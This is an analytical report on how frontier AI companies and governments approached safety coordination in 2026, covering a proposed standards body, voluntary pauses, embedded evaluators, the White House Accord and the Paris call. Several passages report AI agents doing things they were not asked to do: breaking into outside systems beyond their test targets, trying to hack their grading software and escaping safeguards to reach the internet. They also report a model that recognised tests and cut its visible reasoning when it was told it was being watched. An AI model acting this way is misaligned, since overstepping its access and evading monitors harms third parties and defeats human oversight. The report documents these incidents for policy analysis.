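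Some of the critics had no competing model to sell. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A rule that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader more than its pursuers. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, criticised the idea that AI companies could police themselves.

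Someone who had worked with the forum had a different complaint. According to 李's summary, this person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The forum's record partly supports this complaint, since it hasn't stopped its largest members from weakening their promises to pause.

### Where the plan stood in December 2026

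By early December none of the three companies appears to have announced that SAFA had opened, who would run it or who could join. The target of late 2026 or early 2027 had not yet passed, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean they had dropped the plan. But they missed an obvious occasion to promote it on 30 November, when Amodei again called for limits on AI development. He asked Congress to consider compulsory audits and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports.

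Congress had also become more likely to pass safety legislation than it had been in September. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* attributes the change to large Democratic victories in the November elections and growing public concern. A new law could make SAFA unnecessary or give it the official powers its planners first wanted.

Some of SAFA's work was meanwhile going ahead without it. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will probably choose them before SAFA has decided what auditors need to know.

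### Did the companies act without government?

There is a good case that the companies took the initiative. A Google executive, not a government official, proposed the body. When the draft order stalled, the companies could have blamed the White House and stopped, but they kept discussing leaders, tests and auditors, even though the president was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and their lawyers had reason to worry about competitors meeting at all.

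But the companies had first asked for a body with federal oversight, and officials reportedly told them that the government would not do more until they reached an agreement. This was closer to setting a condition than to convening in the usual sense, because the White House set no date and published no text. If the companies believed a private agreement would bring government involvement later, they were still planning around government when they worked without it. Their interest in a chief executive straight from the White House fits that explanation, although an experienced former official would be useful to any new organisation.

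The security incidents of 2026 gave developers another reason to act. In one, OpenAI agents undergoing a safety test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Every developer had reason to fear that the public would blame the whole industry for the next such incident. That pressure didn't depend on the White House, and it may explain why the plan advanced when official support was weak.

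On the reported evidence, the companies didn't need officials to come up with the idea or start the talks, unless the undated White House message came first. They needed government more to make the body work. Only a law could require Meta to take part, and companies that wait for tests risk losing customers to one that doesn't. Government could also reduce the antitrust risk.

Planning SAFA had so far required little of the companies beyond their executives' time. Taking part would demand much more of a company when its finished model failed a test and competitors outside the body were ready to release theirs.

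## Calls by the firms to slow development together

Slowing the development of new models would hurt frontier developers more than any other joint step they have discussed, since they could lose investors, researchers and customers. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work and gave outside evaluators access, and OpenAI proposed common limits on development. No two companies appear to have agreed on a limit by early December. Like the planning for SAFA, these steps came too late to show how the companies would have behaved during the withdrawal.

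Employees raised the idea before most of their chief executives did. In July more than 1,300 people from every American frontier developer signed an open letter about "pacing", which means deliberately slowing progress toward AI that develops better AI. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the letter asked the government to support an international effort to build the necessary technical and governance tools. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter on social media. Their endorsements required nothing of either company, because the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and asked the government to help create it.

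### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Most of the pauses followed break-ins by the companies' own AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They attacked targets they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents in July, in which its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

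For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, a delay that Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, links to OpenAI's discovery that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI paused more of its work in September. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

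Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In November it delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. It moved the start from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also began testing a rule that a new model that advances the frontier can't be used for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work.

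The November delay is the better evidence that a company will slow down by choice. After a break-in, a company has to fix its security anyway, and carrying on as normal would look reckless. Anthropic had no such emergency in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. But Anthropic was also asking Congress for a law at the time, and a visible sacrifice made its request more persuasive. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic described its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

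A company that supports a pause may also still release a product despite worrying results. About half the time, Astra recognised that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. When testers told it that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it. According to Rodriguez, the testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

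### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

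He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so, but he did not want them to stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. Current models show many of these problems, so he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

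Under his three-step plan, companies would admit permanent outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that companies should work on voluntary standards without waiting for new laws, which can take time to pass.

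### Evaluators inside the companies

The evaluators were to have much the same access as employees. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine models during and after training. According to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, Sam Altman responded to the essay by saying that OpenAI would "do the same". No government had brought the two companies together for this, and the White House accord came 17 days later.

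Both companies have since given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six evaluators' work.

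OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows what the evaluators at each company do and the main limits on their work.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Needs approval to publish |
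| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff it may interview |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results | One run only in the first phase |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
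| OpenAI | Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger thezvi's more serious objection, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of the pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the programme a retreat.

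OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something an employee said. This is still more than outsiders had before. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

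Anthropic's terms are closer to its pledge, but it also chooses its own evaluators. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, so the terms were negotiable even at the company that had proposed the idea.

The companies made these promises without government involvement, but it's less clear that they carried them out without it. By the time Anthropic gave METR access, both companies had signed the accord, which called for independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its programme supported its commitments under the accord. California also sued OpenAI that week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The pledges are good evidence that rivals can match each other's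 promises unprompted, but weaker evidence of what the companies would have done if officials had said nothing.

### Proposals for shared limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety thresholds, according to HK01's *OpenAI首席科學家警告︰AI或很快能「自我進化」*. On 22 November he suggested that under such thresholds, developers would commit not to exceed a common capability limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

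He proposed basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2. A lower score means better prediction, so the limit would be a score that no developer's model may go below until monitoring has improved.

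Altman endorsed the proposal, and on 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded on it. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

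The proposal leaves out most of what an agreement would need. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki named neither an initial limit nor a starting date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the later essay did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

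OpenAI published its perplexity figures, although competitors could learn from them, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step toward a common scale. But the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An agreement would also raise the antitrust problem that SAFA faced. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offered companies advice on that problem.

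### Why neither company wants to slow down first

OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that a company that slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. To see why this matters, suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model and can either wait for more safety work or race to release it. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to them, counting both profit and the risk of an accident.

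| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Firms A and B would both rather wait together, for a payoff of 8 each, than race together, for 5 each. But A gets 2 more by racing than by waiting if B waits, and 3 more if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race.

If both promise to wait, the expected penalty for a breach is p × s where, as in the earlier model, p is the chance that somebody notices the breach and s is the penalty if they do. The expected penalty has to exceed 2 to keep A waiting while B waits, and 3 to keep A waiting even if B races.

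| Arrangement | p | s | p × s | If B waits, A gets | If B races, A gets | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | – | – | 0 | 8 by waiting, 10 by racing | 2 by waiting, 5 by racing | Races |
| Promise alone | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 8 by waiting, 9.4 by racing | 2 by waiting, 4.4 by racing | Races |
| Promise with outside verification | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 8 by waiting, 7.3 by racing | 2 by waiting, 2.3 by racing | Waits only if it expects B to wait |
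| Legal penalty without verification | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 | 8 by waiting, 8.4 by racing | 2 by waiting, 3.4 by racing | Races |
| Legal penalty with verification | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 | 8 by waiting, 2.8 by racing | 2 by waiting, −2.2 by racing | Waits either way |

A promise alone changes little because A will probably get away with breaking it. Outside verification makes joint restraint possible, but each company still has to trust the other to wait. A legal penalty removes the need for that trust, but only if someone can detect a breach. With p at 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed 15 for A to wait whatever B did. Outside verification and legal penalties therefore work better together than either does alone.

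A third developer that promised nothing would undermine the verified agreement between A and B. It would face no penalty for racing, and A and B would then both do better by racing too. A law could prevent this by making all three wait.

In the example, A and B choose only once, but real developers release models repeatedly. A might wait this time for fear that B would otherwise race next time. That fear can sustain restraint without a law if each developer can see what the other is doing. It would deter A less if A believed that its next model could build its own successors, because A might then expect to gain a lead that B could never close.

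### Amodei's case for a law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, asks Congress to make restraint compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law for frontier developers with five elements:

- They would assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
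- Every frontier developer would admit evaluators with access like an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- The government could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no figures for them.

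Amodei's main argument for mandatory rules is that one company can put the public at risk even if all the others behave well. The third developer in the example poses this problem, and OpenAI's plan for an agreement among companies does not solve it. He would also let states pass stricter laws, and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they had followed the federal rules.

The essay describes another way to improve safety, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a good practice, attracts recruits because of it, and asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies then copy the practice to avoid losing more candidates. Altman's September reply looks like an example, since he almost immediately matched the pledge to admit evaluators. But OpenAI copied the pledge more fully than the practice, because recruits can read a pledge more easily than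 they can judge an evaluator's contract terms.

Anthropic's own conduct also fits the two-developer example. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying on its own. Anthropic had also already dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. We would expect the shorter wait from a company that loses much less by restraint when its rivals share it, though Amodei could fairly answer that a short trial is a sensible way to start.

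A law could still change little. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that legislators could write a requirement companies couldn't game. His example is the separate framework Anthropic wrote for California's law. The power to block a model would give regulators more leverage than reports alone, if they had the staff to judge when to use it.

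### The case against slowing down together

Mark Zuckerberg objects that companies already have good reasons to move safely. A company whose agents break into somebody else's computers faces lawsuits, repairs and lost trust, as OpenAI found. A company also knows more about its own model than a committee of competitors does, so it can slow down where the danger is and avoid needless delay elsewhere. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Each pause in 2026 was likewise a single company's decision, which supports his view.

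His argument works best for accidents a company could pay for. If a swarm of agents caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as Amodei fears, the developer could go bankrupt and leave the victims with most of the loss. A company that expects to bear only part of the cost will take more risk than the public would want. OpenAI's 2026 pauses also came after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a company can't rely on getting such a mild early warning.

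David Sacks objects that rules of this kind favour large companies, a worry Cohere also raised about SAFA. Large companies can survive months of delay, but a smaller rival may run out of money waiting for approval. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the start-up Argil, shares Cohere's concern about who writes the rules. He also complains that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could shut it down.

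Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's June proposal for regulation suggests where the threshold might fall. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The exemption addresses the worry about small companies better than the worry about future challengers, because a company that grew past the threshold would have to meet requirements that today's leaders never faced while growing.

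InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump argues for lighter rules because China could catch up. Amodei's estimates partly support this argument. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day delay could use up between a quarter and half of that lead, and each new generation of models might bring another delay. A Chinese developer would have no duty to wait, and the American delays would protect nobody if that developer reached the most dangerous capabilities first.

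Amodei replies that the United States can hold China back in other ways. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and do more to prevent distillation and the theft of model weights. These measures could slow China and give American developers time to be careful. Better security helps with both, since a lead is worth little if China can steal the model. But even if every American developer agreed to slow down, this part of the plan would still need government, because companies can't impose export controls on one another's suppliers.

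## The White House Accord and the Paris call of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two presidents persuaded leading AI companies to sign safety pledges. Donald Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both. Federal interest had returned by then, so neither pledge shows how companies behave when the White House is indifferent. But comparing them helps show how much it matters who invites the companies.

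### What six companies signed in Washington

The Accord is one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
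2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether they work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure problems get fixed.

Suppose a company has an alarm that should go off when a model in training tries to reach the internet. The internal team tests the alarm by staging attempts, the auditor runs a separate test, and the board committee hears from both. If the alarm misses one attempt in five, the committee should make sure the company repairs it. None of the four layers requires the company to tell the government, the other signatories or the public.

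Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, so the promise about hacking addressed a problem that was already embarrassing them.

Some signatories had less to change than others. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have internal safety teams, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised 17 days earlier to admit outside evaluators. The outside check was a bigger step for xAI, which in 2025 had removed from its framework a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards.

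The companies kept control of how strict the checks would be. The Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. As with the 2023 promise of outside testing, a company could claim to have kept its word after a very light check. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could close that loophole. SAFA's planners had a similar task in mind.

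The Accord had no penalties or deadlines when it was signed. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But without a deadline, it is hard to show that a company has broken its promise, because one without an auditor can always say it is still looking for one.

The accord's wording may help explain why Zuckerberg signed. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it holds every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to his argument against industry-wide coordination. With this wording, the White House got Zuckerberg and Huang, both opponents of new regulation, to accept outside audits, at least formally.

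### The dates set on 3 December

Nine weeks after the signing, the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and they agreed on dates. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies made these promises:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls.
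- Also by 31 January, "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review the company's compliance with the Accord.

The statement lists SpaceX where the September reports had xAI. Musk runs both, so this is presumably the same signatory.

The first deadline is fairly easy to meet, because by the end of December a company has to announce only a process for adopting controls. It could do so with a small team, a signed contract and a press release. The January standards matter more, but the White House gave no details of what they must contain, and the board meeting is only an aim.

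Even so, the dates make compliance with the Accord easier to check, which raises p in the earlier model. From 1 January a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed the deadline, though nobody can easily check whether the auditor is any good.

Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps toward the third layer before the December meeting, through the arrangements with outside evaluators that they announced in October and November. Both had promised these arrangements before they signed the Accord, so it was at most partly responsible for them. It's also unclear whether OpenAI's evaluators count as auditors, since most of them study its models and tests, not whether its controls work. The December deadline suggests that at least some of the six still had to hire an auditor.

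At the meeting, officials and the companies also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Regular meetings let officials and companies reassure the public together, which gives both a reason to keep attending even if the audits go slowly.

### How the Accord differs from the July 2023 pledge

The July 2023 pledge covered more subjects than the Accord, whose four layers leave out watermarks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, research on bias and privacy, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer. But the pledge applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, whereas the Accord has no such limit and also covers models in training.

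The Accord's reach beyond its six signatories is doubtful. Crowell & Moring point out that the text addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, and that far more companies deploy models than train them. The 2023 pledge started with seven signatories and reached 16 within a year. The Accord had six at the signing, and the White House still listed six in December.

The Accord's biggest improvement on the companies' 2023 promises is that an auditor examines each company's controls. Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept the earlier promises. Each company chooses its own auditor, however, and could pick a lenient one. California may make a lenient choice harder to hide, because laws it enacted in October create a process for validating AI auditors.

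The Accord is weaker on publication than the 2023 pledge, under which companies promised a public report with each significant new model. Those reports gave Wang and colleagues much of the material for their scores. Under the Accord, the auditors report to the board, so a researcher scoring it the same way could probably confirm that a company had a team, an auditor and a committee, but not what any of them had found.

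Follow-up in 2026 was better on dates but worse on the prospect of binding rules. After the 2023 pledge, the Biden administration recruited more signatories and issued an executive order within about three months, but it set no dates for the eight commitments. Trump's officials brought the Accord's signatories back after nine weeks and set some dates. The text of the 2023 pledge called it a first step toward binding obligations, whereas the Accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops, and Trump wanted the companies to police themselves.

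### The Super Intelligence Force and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission took a stricter approach, investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. A commission official confirmed the investigation to Reuters the day after the Accord, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks.

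On 4 October Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair. The other two named leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They are to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The group first met in late October. Its tasks include working out whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

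If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline under the Accord. The task force that met the companies in December was probably this group, and its members may have wanted results to report. That would explain why the companies were given deadlines in December but not in September.

Ferguson is a vice chair of the group that coordinates policy toward the companies, and his commission is investigating some of them. A company under investigation has good reason to look cooperative, so signatories take a risk if they ignore the Accord, even though it has no penalties. The commission could also take an interest in a company that falsely claims in public to have working controls.

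The same pressure could also make the audits less useful. If an auditor writes that a company's monitoring doesn't work, investigators or private plaintiffs may ask for the report. Company lawyers could therefore give the auditor a narrow task or ask for findings orally. Crowell & Moring says state attorneys general, congressional committees and other regulators are also investigating AI harms more aggressively.

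If all six companies meet the December and January dates, it will be hard to say how much the president's invitation contributed, because they were also facing an investigation, lawsuits and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that includes many of the Accord's principles.

### What the Paris call promises

Macron's meeting took place on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the meeting followed a discussion between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June. It also reports the French presidency's claim that the declaration was the first to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim is generous, since 16 companies had made safety commitments at Seoul in 2024,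 and the Paris call mentions them.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) has three main parts. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. At present, one company may report how often a model helped with a dangerous task while another reports only that the risk was acceptable. A standard format would let outsiders compare the two.

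The second part deals with responsibility. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Developers also promise to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- support evaluation by qualified independent experts, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use;
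- work on clear internal governance with independent oversight.

Governments, for their part, recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage.

In the third part, on warnings, the signatories say they want to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious ones, including signs that an AI system is escaping control. They will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. If a company's agent broke into a foreign ministry's computers, this system, if it worked, would quickly warn other governments and developers. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about its agent's breach in June.

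The signatories promised to build a shutdown mechanism but set no level of risk at which a developer must use it to stop a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth. Global News quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa, who does not object to the contents but says that a pledge without regulators to follow it up "will never work". His objection applies equally to the Accord, although the White House did follow up on it.

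France announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The participants also did not all want the same system. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which may limit how far they can share a common framework. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since asked his country's AI Security Institute to develop new international standards with industry, and plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. El Balad's *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed the plan.

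### Who signed

The official lists of signatories to the Paris call do not match. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and notes that the statement is still being updated. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, has nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

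Six governments and nine companies are on both lists, so those names are fairly certain. The three extra governments probably joined after Canada published its list, since their leaders attended the meeting and Global News names Japan among the first to endorse the text. Sakana AI's absence from the later list could mean that it withdrew or that one of the lists is wrong.

| Signatory | Accord, 29 September | Paris call, 9 November |
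|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | On both lists |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Signed | On neither list |
| Microsoft | Attended but did not sign | On both lists |
| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral, Synthesia | Did not sign | On both lists |
| Sakana AI | Did not sign | Canadian list only |
| United States | President signed | On neither list, though the treasury secretary took part |
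| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Not parties | On both lists |
| Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Not parties | Dutch list only |
| LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | Not parties | Canadian list only, as civil society |

Amazon signed neither pledge, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the Washington meeting. BetaKit also reported that Google, Meta and the Chinese government had not signed in Paris. The call remained open, so companies may have joined after these lists appeared.

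### Why some companies signed only one pledge

Four American companies that signed the White House Accord at their president's request are missing from the French president's lists. The American government didn't sign in Paris either. The companies may have seen little benefit in joining a foreign declaration that their government had not endorsed, and some risk of annoying an administration that had objected to European AI rules.

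But all four had signed the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments organised. Nvidia signed in February 2025, after the federal withdrawal had begun. So a foreign host alone can't explain why the four are absent from the Paris lists.

Another possible explanation is the difference between the two texts. The Accord leaves each company to run its own controls and report to its own board, whereas the Paris signatories accepted oversight by national authorities and agreed to publish evaluation findings. This explanation fits Meta well, because Meta had also refused to sign the European code of practice, but it fits Google badly. Google had signed the whole code, and Demis Hassabis had proposed a standards body under federal oversight. A company that accepted those terms should have had little reason to fear the Paris text, which included the qualifier "where appropriate".

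Timing may account for some of the difference. The version on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page lists "verification" among the urgent priorities and the Canadian version does not, which suggests that officials adjusted the text on the day. A large company's lawyers may want more time to review a text that is still changing. But companies could sign without attending the meeting, and at least two did, since the French presidency counted seven companies there and at least nine signed. These accounts do not show whether Google and Meta were asked and refused.

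Microsoft, the opposite case, signed in Paris but not at the White House, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was there. It had already signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the European code, so it seems unlikely to have objected to an internal team and an auditor. Perhaps the White House wanted only certain companies' signatures, but it did not limit them to model developers in the usual sense, since Nvidia, which signed, is best known for its chips. Microsoft's signature in Paris shows that a large American developer would join a foreign pledge that its own government had not signed.

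Cohere's choice is easier to understand. Its chief executive had complained that the largest American companies wanted to write the safety rules themselves, whereas governments and smaller developers helped write the Paris text. Cohere also had a reason to stay on good terms with its own government, which had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company.

The strongest evidence that the White House mattered as a host comes from Meta. It had rejected the European code, opposed industry-wide coordination and was missing from the Paris lists, but it signed in Washington and took part again in December. The host seems to have mattered much less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had promised outside evaluation before either president's event and then signed both texts. The White House got Meta to join them with a text under which the company would answer mainly to its own board.
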